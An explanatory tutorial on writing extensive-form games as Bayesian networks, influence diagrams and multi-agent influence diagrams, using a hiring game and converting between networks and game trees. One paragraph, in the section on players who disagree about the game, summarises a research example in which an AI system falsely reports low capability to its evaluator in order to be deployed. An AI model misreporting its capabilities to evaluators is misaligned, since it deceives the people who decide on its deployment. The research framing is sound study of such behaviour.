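# Representing Extensive-Form Games as Bayesian Networks with Chance, Decision and Utility Nodes

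## Background: game trees, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams

An extensive-form game is a mathematical description of a situation in which several people act over time, often without knowing everything that has happened before. Game theorists usually draw it as a tree, with one branch for each possible course of play. They can also draw it as a directed graph with one node per variable, and this graph is often much smaller than the tree. Chance sets some variables, players choose others, and each player's utility depends on the resulting values. Once every player has a rule for choosing, the graph is a Bayesian network, a standard tool of statistics and artificial intelligence, and one can answer questions about the game by ordinary probabilistic inference.

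With this method, an analyst can write a game described in words as a graph and convert between the graph and a game tree. They can also compute what a player should expect from each action, given what that player knows, and find equilibria, sometimes by solving the game in pieces. The same calculations, done with more care, cover players who forget and players who reason imperfectly. Most of the earlier work behind the method concerns either games or probabilities, but not both.

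### Game trees

The running example is a small game between a worker and an employer. The worker is hard-working with probability 0.3 and otherwise lazy. The worker knows their own type and chooses whether to attend university. The employer sees that choice but not the worker's type, and then hires or rejects the worker. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and attending university lowers the payoff of a hard-working worker by 1 and of a lazy one by 6. The employer gains 3 from hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and gets 0 from rejecting either. The story follows an example in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021), where an algorithm decides for the company.

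The extensive form of a game consists of a list of players and a tree that starts from a single node, the root. Every node except the end points, called leaves, belongs to a player or to chance. The edges out of a player's node are the actions open to that player, and the edges out of a chance node have fixed probabilities. Each leaf has a payoff for every player. In the hiring game, chance moves at the root, the worker moves at one of two nodes, the employer moves at one of four, and the tree ends in eight leaves.

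| Type | University | Employer | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | attends | hires | 4 | 3 |
| Hard-working | attends | rejects | −1 | 0 |
| Hard-working | avoids | hires | 5 | 3 |
| Hard-working | avoids | rejects | 0 | 0 |
| Lazy | attends | hires | −1 | −2 |
| Lazy | attends | rejects | −6 | 0 |
| Lazy | avoids | hires | 5 | −2 |
| Lazy | avoids | rejects | 0 | 0 |

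Information sets represent the employer's ignorance of the worker's type. An information set is a group of nodes that belong to one player, offer the same actions, and look the same to that player when choosing. The employer's four nodes form two information sets, one for "attended" and one for "avoided", and each set contains one node for a hard-working worker and one for a lazy worker. Each of the worker's two nodes is in its own set. A player must act the same way at every node in an information set because the player can't tell the nodes apart.

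A behaviour strategy gives a player a probability distribution over actions at each of that player's information sets. (A mixed strategy is slightly different: the player randomises once, before play, over complete plans. For players with perfect memories the two come to the same thing.) A strategy profile is one strategy for each player. Together with the chance probabilities, a profile $\sigma$ fixes the probability $P^\sigma(\rho)$ of every path $\rho$ from the root to a leaf, and player $i$'s expected utility is the average payoff over those paths:

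$$U^i(\sigma)=\sum_\rho P^\sigma(\rho)\,u^i(\rho).$$

Suppose the employer hires exactly those who attended, a hard-working worker always attends, and a lazy worker attends with probability 0.1. The path "lazy, attends, hired" then has probability 0.7 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.07. The worker's expected utility is 0.3 × 4 + 0.07 × (−1) + 0.63 × 0 = 1.13, and the employer's is 0.3 × 3 + 0.07 × (−2) = 0.76. Working from the leaves upwards gives the same figures. artint.info's textbook treatment, *Representations of Games*, defines the utility at each node this way, averaging over the branches at a chance node and following the strategy at a player's node.

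The worker in that profile could do better. A lazy worker who never attends raises the worker's expected utility from 1.13 to 1.2. A profile is a Nash equilibrium when no such improvement exists for anyone: for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $\hat\sigma^i$,

$$U^i(\sigma^i,\sigma^{-i})\;\ge\;U^i(\hat\sigma^i,\sigma^{-i}),$$

where $\sigma^{-i}$ stands for the strategies of all the other players, held fixed. The corrected profile passes. A hard-working worker gets 4 by attending and 0 by avoiding; a lazy one gets −1 by attending and 0 by avoiding. An employer who faces a graduate gets 3 by hiring, and one who faces a non-graduate would lose 2.

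In another equilibrium, the employer rejects everybody and neither type attends university. Given that the employer rejects everybody, attending would only lower either type's payoff. Given that neither type attends, the employer's expected payoff from hiring a non-graduate is 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5, so rejecting is better. Game theorists use stricter conditions, such as subgame perfection, to rule out equilibria that depend on implausible behaviour in positions that play never reaches.

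### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network describes a joint probability distribution over several variables by means of a graph. The graph is directed and acyclic: its edges are arrows, and no route along the arrows leads back to its own start. If an arrow runs from A to B, then A is a parent of B. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. A variable without parents simply has a prior distribution. Multiplying the tables together gives the joint distribution:

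$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P\big(v_k\mid \text{parents of } v_k\big).$$

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition, in which a graph and a distribution form a Bayesian network if the distribution has this factorisation.

*Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams* (Shenoy, 2009) gives a medical example in which a disease causes a pathological state, which causes a symptom, so the graph is disease → state → symptom. One patient in ten has the disease. The pathological state occurs in 80% of patients with the disease and 15% of patients without the disease. The symptom appears in 70% of patients with the state and 20% of patients without it. The probability that a patient has all three is 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.056.

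Inference means computing the probability of some variables given the values of others. The joint probabilities of all cases with the symptom sum to 0.3075, and those of the cases that also include the disease sum to 0.056 + 0.004 = 0.060. A patient with the symptom therefore has the disease with probability 0.060 / 0.3075, or about 0.195, which is nearly twice the prior.

The network for this example needs five numbers, while an unrestricted distribution over three yes-or-no variables needs seven. The difference is small here, but it grows quickly with the number of variables. With 50 yes-or-no variables and at most three parents each, the network's tables hold no more than 400 free numbers, while the full joint distribution has 2⁵⁰ entries, more than a quadrillion.

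### Reading independence off the graph

The saving comes from the missing arrows. Each missing arrow limits which variables can carry information about which others, and Pearl's d-separation criterion (the "d" stands for "directional") lets one read those limits from the graph alone. DAGitty's *d-Separation Without Tears* explains dependence in terms of connection, where two variables can be dependent only if an open path joins them. A path can follow arrows in either direction. Whether it is open depends on which variables are already known and on how the arrows meet at each step, which they can do in only a few ways.

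**Chain, A → B → C.** In Shenoy's example, 60% of patients with the disease show the symptom, compared with 27.5% of other patients, so the disease is informative about the symptom. But if a test reveals that a patient has the pathological state, the probability of the symptom is 0.7 with or without the disease, because knowing the middle variable blocks the path.

Two smoke alarms that respond to the same possible fire form a **fork**, A ← B → C. Suppose a fire has probability 0.1, and each alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if there is a fire and 0.1 if there isn't. Each alarm then sounds with probability 0.18 overall, but if the first has sounded, the probability for the second rises to 0.5. Here too, knowing the middle variable blocks the path, so if we know there is no fire, the second alarm sounds with probability 0.1 whether or not the first does.

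**Collider, A → B ← C.** Two neighbours each toss a coin to decide whether to phone the fire brigade, and a call gets through only if exactly one of them phones. The tosses are independent, so the first neighbour's choice is no guide to the second's. But someone who learns that a call got through can infer either neighbour's choice from the other's. A collider blocks a path until its value is known. Indirect evidence about its value also opens the path. For example, the arrival of a fire engine is evidence that a call got through, so learning of it makes the neighbours' choices dependent.

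A set of known variables blocks a path of any length if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider where neither the middle variable nor any of its descendants is in the set. The set d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a graph whose arrows are C → A, C → D, D → A and D → B. Knowing C does not d-separate A from B, because the fork A ← D → B stays open, but knowing D does, because it blocks both that fork and the longer path A ← C → D → B.

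If a set d-separates two variables, they are independent given that set in every distribution that factorises over the graph. If it does not, they are dependent given the set in at least one such distribution, but may be independent in others. D-separation therefore lets an analyst rule out an influence before knowing any of the probabilities. This is useful in games, where some of the probabilities are the players' strategies and are unknown until the game is solved.

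### Influence diagrams: one decision-maker

Bayesian networks have no nodes for decisions. Influence diagrams do, and decision analysts developed them because their decision trees had become unmanageable. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, analysts first used influence diagrams in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to value the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. The region presented too many scenarios for a conventional decision tree, which is a game tree with one player. The standard account is *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), a paper from the early 1980s that the journal *Decision Analysis* later reprinted. Howard and Matheson wanted a description formal enough for a computer and plain enough for people without technical training.

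An influence diagram has three kinds of node: chance variables (ovals or circles), decisions (rectangles) and utilities (diamonds). An arrow into a chance node means the same as in a Bayesian network. An arrow into a utility node comes from a variable that the utility depends on. An arrow into a decision node, called an information edge, means that the decision-maker knows the value at the arrow's tail when choosing.

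Shenoy's example continues with a physician who sees whether the patient has the symptom and then decides whether to treat. The diagram gains a decision node, with one information edge from the symptom, and a utility node whose parents are the treatment, the disease and the pathological state. The physician sees neither the disease nor the pathological state, so no edge runs from them to the decision. For a patient with the symptom, the expected utility is 5.76 with treatment and 5.60 without. For a patient without the symptom, it is 4.42 with treatment and 8.98 without. The best policy is to treat only patients with the symptom, which gives an expected utility of 7.99.

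A decision tree leads to the same policy but takes more work to set up. Its branches follow the order in which the physician learns things, so the symptom comes first, and the tree requires the probability of the state given the symptom, then of the disease given both. Medical knowledge usually provides the probabilities of effects given their causes. The influence diagram uses these directly, but for the tree someone must first convert them with Bayes' theorem.

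A tree also grows much faster than a diagram. It has a separate path for every scenario, so $n$ yes-or-no variables make $2^n$ paths, which is 16 for the physician's four variables and far too many to draw for 50. The diagram grows by one node per variable. Solving it can still take a lot of computation, since inference in a large and densely connected network is hard. On a problem as small as the physician's, the gain is slight, and Shenoy counts 59 arithmetical operations for the tree and 49 for the diagram. Trees have an advantage when the available choices depend heavily on what has happened earlier, because a tree leaves out the branches that cannot occur, while a diagram has to include every variable in every scenario.

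### From one player to several

An influence diagram can include more than one decision-maker. The decision analyst Ross Shachter had noticed this by 1986, but Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, remark that the idea then seems to have lain dormant. La Mura (2013), in *Game Networks*, a conference paper from 2000 that went online in 2013, proposed a graph with arrows for probabilities and undirected edges for utilities, and proved that every finite extensive-form game can be represented this way. In La Mura's example, a bully sees what a stranger orders in a pub before deciding whether to pick a fight; the tree needs 16 payoff numbers and the game network 8. Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, gives each player decision and utility nodes in one shared diagram, which is closer to Howard and Matheson's original.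 The journal version, Koller and Milch (2003), brought it to readers in economics. Around 2010, David Wolpert and Ritchie Lee, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, developed the network-form game, which has utility functions instead of utility nodes and was designed from the start with imperfectly rational players in mind. Lee and Wolpert (2011), in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters*, applied a restricted "semi" version, with one decision per player, to pilots on a collision course. Lee, Wolpert and colleagues (2012), in *Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to games that repeat over many time steps and tested it on a cyber attack on a power grid.

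## Writing a game down as a network

To write a game as a network, an analyst lists the variables, marks who sets each one, draws the edges, fills in the chance tables and states the utilities, in that order. The edges take the most thought because they record who knows what. The procedure is nearly the same for network-form games and MAIDs, although their formal definitions differ.

### The hiring game step by step

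The hiring game has three variables: Type (hard-working or lazy), Attendance (attends or avoids university) and Hiring (hires or rejects). Each variable's values must be mutually exclusive and cover every case. It also helps to use separate variables for things that different parties determine or observe. A variable with values such as "hard-working graduate" would cause problems because chance determines the worker's type, the worker chooses whether to attend university, and the employer observes only attendance.

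Each variable then gets an owner. Chance sets Type, the worker sets Attendance, and the employer sets Hiring. Lee and Wolpert use chance nodes for every part of a system that is not a human decision-maker, so an automatic cockpit alarm is a chance node even if it follows a fixed rule, in which case its probability table contains only zeros and ones.

Type has no incoming edges because nothing influences it. Workers know their own type, so an information edge runs from Type to Attendance. The employer sees whether the worker went to university, so another runs from Attendance to Hiring. An information edge makes a value available to a player without forcing the player to use it. For example, in the equilibrium where the employer rejects everybody, the employer sees the worker's choice but ignores it. Hammond and colleagues draw information edges as dotted lines and all other edges as solid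 ones.

Players often see something only roughly, and the observation then needs its own chance node between the true value and the decision. Lee and Wolpert, in *Game Theoretic Modeling of Human Behavior in Mid-Air Encounters*, put a layer of such nodes between the aircraft's real positions and the pilots. One node holds what a pilot sees and another holds what the collision-warning sensors register, both with random error. If the employer in the hiring game read a reference letter, the letter would be a chance node with Type as its parent and an information edge to Hiring. Its table would give the probability of a good letter for each type.

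Without the letter, there is only one chance table to fill in, the one for Type. The decision nodes get no tables at this stage, because the players will supply them. Once the worker has a decision rule $\sigma_W$ and the employer a rule $\sigma_E$, the game is a Bayesian network with the joint distribution

$$P(t,a,h)=P(t)\,\sigma_W(a\mid t)\,\sigma_E(h\mid a),$$

where $t$, $a$ and $h$ are values of Type, Attendance and Hiring.

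That leaves the utilities. Write $[\,\cdot\,]$ for 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, and let $c(t)$ be the cost of studying, which is 1 for a hard-working worker and 6 for a lazy one. Then

$$u_W(t,a,h)=5\,[h=\text{hires}]-c(t)\,[a=\text{attends}],$$

$$u_E(t,h)=[h=\text{hires}]\,\big(3\,[t=\text{hard-working}]-2\,[t=\text{lazy}]\big).$$

Drawn as a MAID, the game has the following graph.

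| Node | Kind | Parents | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Chance | None | 0.3 hard-working, 0.7 lazy |
| Attendance | Worker's decision | Type | Left to the worker |
| Hiring | Employer's decision | Attendance | Left to the employer |
| Worker's utility | Utility | Type, Attendance, Hiring | $u_W$ |
| Employer's utility | Utility | Type, Hiring | $u_E$ |

### What the missing edges mean

No edge runs from Type to Hiring, so the employer cannot use one rule for hard-working applicants and another for lazy ones. The game tree expresses the same restriction by grouping four nodes into two information sets. The employer may still learn something about the worker's type by seeing Attendance, which Type influences. If every hard-working worker attends university and one lazy worker in ten does, a graduate is hard-working with probability 0.30 / 0.37, or about 0.81.

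The employer's utility has no edge from Attendance because the employer does not care about the degree itself. A hard-working employee is worth 3 with or without one, so a degree matters to the employer only as evidence of whether the worker is hard-working. The tree's payoffs contain the same information, but a reader has to compare rows to find it. Hammond and colleagues count the diagram's clarity on this point as an advantage. An analyst who thought that universities also teach useful skills would add an edge from Attendance to the employer's utility, and the employer's payoff table would grow from four entries to eight.

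### The two formal definitions

Lee and Wolpert define a semi network-form game with $N$ players as a quintuple $(G,X,u,R,\pi)$:

- $G$ is a finite directed acyclic graph with node set $V$.
- $X$ is the product of finite sets $X_v$, one for each node $v$ and each with at least two elements. An element of $X$ gives every variable a value, so it describes one complete play of the game.
- $u$ is a function from $X$ to $\mathbb{R}^N$, whose $i$-th component is player $i$'s utility.
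- $R$ divides $V$ into $N+1$ parts. Each of the first $N$ parts contains exactly one node, the decision of the corresponding player, and the last part contains all the chance nodes.
- $\pi$ gives each chance node a probability distribution for every combination of its parents' values.

In the hiring game, $G$ is the chain Type → Attendance → Hiring, and $X$ has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 elements, one for each leaf of the tree. The first part of $R$ contains Attendance, the second contains Hiring, and the third contains Type. $u$ consists of the functions $u_W$ and $u_E$, and $\pi$ contains one table, for Type.

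A MAID, as Koller and Milch define it, starts from a set of players, a set of chance variables and, for each player $a$, a set $\mathcal{D}_a$ of decision variables and a set $\mathcal{U}_a$ of utility variables. All the variables are nodes of one directed acyclic graph. Chance and decision variables have finitely many values, and each chance variable has a conditional probability table. The value of a utility variable is a fixed function of its parents' values, and it cannot be a parent of anything. A player's total utility is the sum of that player's utility variables, so under a strategy profile $\sigma$ player $a$ expects

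$$EU_a(\sigma)=\sum_{U\in\mathcal{U}_a}\;\sum_{\mathbf{pa}}U(\mathbf{pa})\,P_\sigma(\mathbf{pa}),$$

where $\mathbf{pa}$ runs over the combinations of values of $U$'s parents and $P_\sigma$ is the distribution of the induced Bayesian network.

| | Semi network-form game | MAID |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of node | Chance and decision | Chance, decision and utility |
| Decisions per player | One | Any number |
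| Chance probabilities | $\pi$ | A table for each chance variable |
| A player's utility | One function of all variables | A sum over the player's utility nodes |
| Nodes in the hiring game | 3 | 5 |
| Edges in the hiring game | 2 | 7 |

Readers of both literatures may confuse two uses of the symbol $\pi$. In the quintuple it stands for the fixed chance probabilities, but Hammond and colleagues use it for the players' decision rules, which the quintuple leaves open. They also distinguish the diagram, which consists of the players and the graph, from the "multi-agent influence model", which adds the possible values, probabilities and utilities. Two hiring games that differ only in their study costs therefore have the same diagram but are different models.

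### One utility function or several utility nodes

In a network-form game, a player's utility can be any function of the game's variables, and the graph does not show this dependence. Lee and Wolpert point out that a game with simultaneous moves and no chance events is a network-form game with no edges. The same game drawn as a MAID has an edge to each player's utility from every decision that affects it. The textbook version at artint.info, the "multiagent decision network", falls between the two, with one utility node for each agent.

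Using one utility node or a sum of several does not limit which preferences one can describe, because a sum is itself a function of the variables, and one node with enough parents can represent any such function. But splitting a utility can reduce the number of table entries and reveal structure. The worker's utility splits into a job node, whose parent is Hiring and whose value is 5 or 0, and a study-cost node with parents Type and Attendance. Together they need 2 + 4 = 6 entries, against 8 for the undivided table. The employer's utility cannot be split into a function of Type plus a function of Hiring. In such a sum, the difference between a hard-working and a lazy applicant would be the same whether or not the employer hired them, but it is 5 for an applicant who gets the job and 0 for one who doesn't.

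Some utilities are given as formulas. The pilots' utility in Lee and Wolpert's three-aircraft model has three terms. The first, which is heavily weighted, falls as the forecast distance between aircraft shrinks. The other two penalise departures from the current course and from the recommended manoeuvre. A MAID could represent each term as a utility node. If a simulator computes the forecast distance from the positions and moves of all the aircraft, a single function is more convenient because nobody has to write out a table. A MAID is better for finding out from the graph which decisions depend on which others.

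### One decision or several

Koller and Milch introduce MAIDs with a story about two neighbours. Alice wants to build a patio, but Bob's tree blocks her view of the sea, so she considers poisoning it. Bob can't tell whether she has poisoned the tree, but he can see whether it is getting sick, and he may pay for a tree doctor. Before winter, Alice decides whether to build the patio. She knows whether a doctor came but can't observe the tree's health directly.

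In the graph, Alice's decision whether to poison the tree is a parent of the chance node for the tree's sickness. An information edge runs from sickness to Bob's decision whether to call the tree doctor. Another chance node, for the tree's death, has the sickness and Bob's decision as parents. Alice's patio decision has information edges from Bob's decision and from her own earlier one. Because Alice owns two decision nodes, a semi network-form game cannot represent this story with her as a single player.

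Lee and colleagues mention that this restriction can be avoided by treating a person's past and future selves as different players with the same utility function. That can change the equilibria. Suppose someone chooses left or right twice and gets 1 for choosing left both times, 2 for choosing right both times and 0 otherwise. A single player who controls both decisions chooses right both times. If the two selves are separate players and each follows the rule "always left", the worse payoff of 1 is a Nash equilibrium outcome, because either self would reduce it to 0 by deviating alone.

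### The full network-form game

The full form lets a player control several decision nodes. It also has branch nodes, which Lee and Wolpert say the semi version lacks but do not define there. Lee and colleagues add that the full form can represent unawareness, where a player does not know that some part of the game is possible.

The formal definition is in Wolpert and Lee's *Network-form games: using Bayesian networks to represent non-cooperative games*, a working paper from NASA's Ames Research Center. Their 2011 chapter on pilots lists it as "in preparation", and it does not appear to be publicly available. The documentation for PyNFG, a Python package for network-form games, refers newcomers to the papers on semi network-form games and their extension to repeated time steps. The usable published definition is therefore the one for semi network-form games. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach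 us?* (2009) uses a related construction that divides the nodes of a Bayesian network among the players, with Nature as an additional player, so that a joint strategy fixes the whole network.

Like an influence diagram, a network without branch nodes has the weakness that every variable takes a value, even in plays where it makes no sense. Gal and Pfeffer (2008), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, give a baseball example with a variable for whether a runner is thrown out while stealing a base. If the manager doesn't order the steal, the runner can't be thrown out, but the network still includes the variable, with probability zero on "thrown out". Four of the sixteen rows in the utility table are blank because they describe impossible events.

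### Game networks

In La Mura's game networks, as in a network-form game, arrows show what chance events depend on and what players can observe. Undirected edges represent preferences, with a separate set for each player. La Mura calls the graph a "G frame" when probabilities are specified only for chance events, and a "G net" once they are also specified for every player. This corresponds to the difference between a MAID and its induced Bayesian network.

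The undirected edges record a kind of independence based on ratios. All utilities must first be positive, which one can arrange by adding a constant. La Mura then picks a reference value for each variable and asks by what factor a player's utility changes when some variables $A$ move away from their reference values $x_A^0$ and the others stay fixed at $x_{-A}$:

$$w(x_A\mid x_{-A})=\frac{u(x_A,\,x_{-A})}{u(x_A^0,\,x_{-A})}.$$

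If that factor does not depend on another variable, no utility edge needs to join them. In the hiring game, the employer's only utility edge joins Type and Hiring.

The worker's utility shows how a game network differs from a MAID. MAIDs suit utilities that add up, and getting the job adds 5 whether or not the worker attended, so the MAID could put the job and the cost of studying in separate nodes. Game networks suit utilities that multiply, and the numbers must be positive. Adding 7 to all the worker's payoffs makes them so. Being hired then raises a hard-working graduate's utility from 6 to 11, a factor of about 1.83, and a hard-working non-graduate's from 7 to 12, a factor of about 1.71. The factors differ whatever constant one adds, so the game network needs an edge between Hiring and Attendance.

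La Mura's theorem that every finite extensive-form game has a game network is also limited, because the network constructed in its proof loses the order of moves and may be very large. The proof turns the game into a single simultaneous choice of complete plans, then gives each player one node containing all of that player's plans.

### Players who disagree about the game

An ordinary network can represent a player's private type, such as their costs, abilities or tastes, as a chance node with an information edge to that player. The players must agree on the type's probabilities, because the node has only one probability table and the analysis assumes that everybody knows what is in it.

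Suppose that the worker wrongly believes that 60% of applicants are hard-working and that everyone knows this. In the game the worker imagines, hiring an applicant at random is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 to the employer, and in one equilibrium nobody attends university and the employer hires everybody. A worker who expects this equilibrium doesn't attend university. The employer knows that the correct figure is 30% and expects no worker to attend, so it values a non-graduate at −0.5 and rejects the applicant, and both get nothing. A single table for Type cannot represent both the worker's belief of 0.6 and the correct probability of 0.3.

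Gal and Pfeffer give each view of the game its own "block", which is a complete MAID, and link the blocks into a network of influence diagrams. A new kind of chance node, Mod[β, D], provides the links. Its values are blocks, and its table gives player β's beliefs about which block the owner of decision D is using for D. The hiring example needs a top-level block with 0.3 in the table for Type and a second block with 0.6. In the top-level block, Mod[worker, Hiring] puts probability 1 on the second block, because the worker expects the employer to follow the rule that is best in that block. If the employer did not know about the worker's mistake, a third block would represent the game that the employer believes both of them are playing.

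The graph inside each block is acyclic, but the blocks can refer to one another in a circle, which represents endless reasoning of the form "I think that you think that I think". If a player follows a habit or an expert's advice, a block can replace that player's decision with a chance node. Players can also have doubts about themselves. In one of Gal and Pfeffer's examples, a company's executives know that they will become too optimistic about sales after they advertise, and they take this into account when deciding whether to advertise.

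Gal and Pfeffer give a procedure that converts any network of influence diagrams into a single MAID, so these networks can't express anything that MAIDs can't. The procedure copies the blocks, duplicates whatever follows a decision for each player, and adds nodes that pass on the action from whichever block the Mod node selects. The resulting MAID is correct but hard to read, even in the example with two baseball managers. Economists usually describe such situations with Bayesian games, where a "type" contains everything a player privately knows and believes. A poker player's type would combine the player's cards with the player's opinion of how often the opponent bluffs. In a network of influence diagrams, the cards are parents of the decision, and the blocks represent the opinion. Converting a Bayesian game into a network of influence diagrams takes linear time, but the reverse conversion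 can produce an exponentially larger description.

Gal and Pfeffer tested the idea on rock-paper-scissors, with a program that considered whether its opponent was following a pattern, second-guessing it or third-guessing it. The program played ten matches of 3,000 rounds against each of ten leading entries from a programming competition, and on average it beat every one. However, Gal and Pfeffer limited the opponents to the last 100 rounds of history, although their own program used only four, and stopped the former champion from switching to random play when it was losing.

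Disagreement can extend to the graph itself. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, define a set $\mathcal{S}$ of "subjective MAIDs" and mark one of them as the true situation. Each subjective MAID $S$ consists of an ordinary MAID and, for every player $i$, a probability distribution $P_i^S$ over the whole set. Since each member of the set carries beliefs about the set, beliefs about beliefs can continue to any depth. A coherence condition requires players to know their own minds:

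$$P_i^S\big(\{S'\in\mathcal{S}:P_i^{S'}=P_i^S\}\big)=1.$$

In words, player $i$ gives no probability to situations in which player $i$ would hold different beliefs.

In their example, a person tests whether an AI system reports its capability honestly. Both players can see the capability, and the person wants to deploy the system only if the report is true. The system wants to be deployed, but it mistakes the exercise for a test of dangerous capabilities, in which the person can't see its capability and wants to deploy only a weak system. The true graph therefore has an information edge from capability to the person's decision, and the system's graph lacks it. A highly capable system reports low capability, and the person sees that the report is false and refuses to deploy it. These choices are not an equilibrium of either game. The players' beliefs also can't come from a shared prior. The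 system is certain of the wrong game whatever its capability, so a shared prior would have to give the true game probability zero, and no evidence could then make the person certain of it.

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium exists when the set of subjective MAIDs is finite, every variable has finitely many values and no player forgets anything. They also explain why such an equilibrium may be a poor prediction. The person is certain of the true game, so behaviour in the game that only the system believes in has no effect on the person's expected utility. In equilibrium the person can therefore act at random there, though the system has no reason to expect that. Their alternative limits the depth of the beliefs. It starts at the deepest level, where a player treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed, and works back up through best responses.

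The two approaches are closer than Foxabbott and colleagues suggest. They say that networks of influence diagrams assume a common prior over types, but Gal and Pfeffer present their examples of conflicting beliefs as a way to drop that assumption. In one example, Bob is sure that a runner is slow but thinks it 80% likely that Alice believes the runner is fast, and a second block represents the view he attributes to her. A more useful difference is that a network of influence diagrams can be converted into a single MAID, so methods for MAIDs apply to it directly. An incomplete-information MAID has no single graph, and analysing it involves comparing whole games.

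### Mistakes and how they show

Leaving out an information edge takes knowledge away from a player. Without the edge from Attendance to Hiring, the employer has only one decision context and must treat graduates and non-graduates alike. Hiring everyone is worth −0.5, so the employer rejects everyone, no worker has a reason to study, and the equilibrium in which hard-working workers attend university disappears. Counting contexts reveals the error. A decision node has one context for each combination of its parents' values, and the number of contexts should match the number of situations the player can tell apart in the story. An extra edge also changes the results. With an edge from Type to Hiring, the employer hires exactly the hard-working applicants and no worker gets a degree.

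If a player makes several decisions, each later one normally needs edges from that player's earlier decisions and from everything the player knew when making them. In Foxabbott and colleagues' formal statement of this condition, the player's decisions must have an order $D_1,\dots,D_m$ such that, whenever $D_j$ comes before $D_k$, both $D_j$ and all its parents are parents of $D_k$. In the story of the neighbours, leaving out the edge from the poison to the patio would mean that when Alice decides whether to build the patio, she no longer remembers whether she poisoned the tree. Her rule for building could then not depend directly on whether she had done so. Analysts sometimes leave out such edges deliberately to model a forgetful player.

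A cycle usually means that one node stands for the same quantity at two different times. In the power-grid game of Lee and colleagues, the operator reads the voltages and adjusts a transformer, which changes the voltages. With only one voltage node, arrows run from it to the operator's decision and back. No ordering of the nodes then puts every parent before its children, and the product of the tables no longer defines a probability distribution. Using one voltage node for before the adjustment and another for after it removes the cycle. To do this at every time step, Lee and colleagues draw a single step as a small graph and join copies of it, merging nodes at the end of one step with the matching root nodes of the next, for 100 steps in their experiments. Cycles also arise from drawing an expectation as an edge. Workers may go to university because employers hire graduates, but they do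 not see the employer's decision before making their own, so no edge runs from Hiring to Attendance. Their expectations are accounted for when solving the game.

A utility node in a MAID cannot have children, and software that enforces the definition should reject a graph where one does. The mistake tends to appear when somebody in the game reacts to a payoff. If the employer's profit this year decides whether the firm can recruit next year, profit should be a separate chance node, with a table that computes it from Type and Hiring. It can then be a parent of both the employer's utility and the next hiring decision. The same applies when a player cares about someone else's payoff. A worker who wants the firm to do well needs a utility node whose parents are either Type and Hiring or the profit node, with no arrow from the employer's utility.

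## Converting a network into a game tree and back

Game theorists have studied trees for much longer than networks, and most software for solving games takes a tree as input, so an analyst who has written a game as a network may need to convert it. Converting a tree into a network is also useful, because a tree does not directly show which variables depend on which.

Koller and Milch's method for converting a network into a game tree extends Judea Pearl's method for turning an influence diagram into a decision tree. Hammond and colleagues gave procedures for converting in both directions and proved that they preserve Nash equilibria. Fox's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (2024), restates both procedures with some corrections.

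### From network to tree

The conversion has five steps.

1. Choose the variables on which the tree will branch. They must include every decision and every variable that some player observes before deciding.
2. Put these variables in an order that respects the arrows, so that causes come before their effects.
3. Let the root branch on the first variable, every node on the next level branch on the second, and so on. Label each node with the values on the path that leads to it.
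4. Put two nodes of the same decision in one information set exactly when their labels agree on the values of that decision's parents.
5. Use inference in the network to find the probability of each branch at a chance node and each player's payoff at each leaf.

In the hiring game, the arrows allow only the order Type, Attendance, Hiring. The root branches on Type, the two nodes below it on Attendance, and the four below those on Hiring, so the tree has 7 internal nodes and 8 leaves. The worker's two nodes are labelled "hard-working" and "lazy". Type is a parent of Attendance, so the worker knows which node they are at, and each node forms its own information set. The employer's nodes have labels such as "lazy, attends". Only Attendance is a parent of Hiring, so the two "attends" nodes form one information set and the two "avoids" nodes form another. The table for Type gives the branch probabilities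 of 0.3 and 0.7, and the utility functions give the payoffs at the leaves.

Some graphs allow several orders of moves in the tree. If two players move at the same time, neither decision is an ancestor of the other, and either can come first. The information sets then hide the earlier move from the player who comes later. Three simultaneous moves give six possible trees, so Hammond and colleagues define the output of their procedure as a set of trees. The analyst can use any of them, since they all describe the same game.

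Step 3 produces a symmetric tree, in which every path branches on the same variables in the same order. Hammond and colleagues then delete any chance-node branch with probability zero. In the baseball example, where a runner can't be thrown out unless the manager orders a steal, this removes the "thrown out" branch from every path without a steal.

### Leaving variables out of the tree

To find equilibria, a game tree only has to include the decisions and what the players observe. Koller and Milch's conversion branches on these alone and averages over the rest, which keeps the tree smaller. An analyst who wants the tree to record the whole structure of the network can instead branch on every chance and decision variable.

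This reduction does not shrink the tree for the hiring game, where all three variables are decisions or observations. Shenoy's physician, however, sees a patient's symptom but not the disease or the pathological state behind it. The reduced tree for that problem branches only on the symptom and the treatment, so it has 3 internal nodes and 4 leaves, compared with 15 and 16 in the full tree. Summing over the disease and the state gives the probability of the symptom branch and the expected utilities at the four leaves. These match the influence diagram, so the best policy and its value do not change.

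In general, if $\ell$ is the label of a leaf, player $a$'s payoff there is

$$\sum_{U\in\mathcal{U}_a}\;\sum_{\mathbf{pa}}U(\mathbf{pa})\,P_\sigma(\mathbf{pa}\mid \ell),$$

which is the expected total of the player's utility nodes given everything in the label. Hammond and colleagues' text reads the payoff directly off the leaf's label, which works only if the label fixes every parent of the utility nodes. Fox's version uses the expected value.

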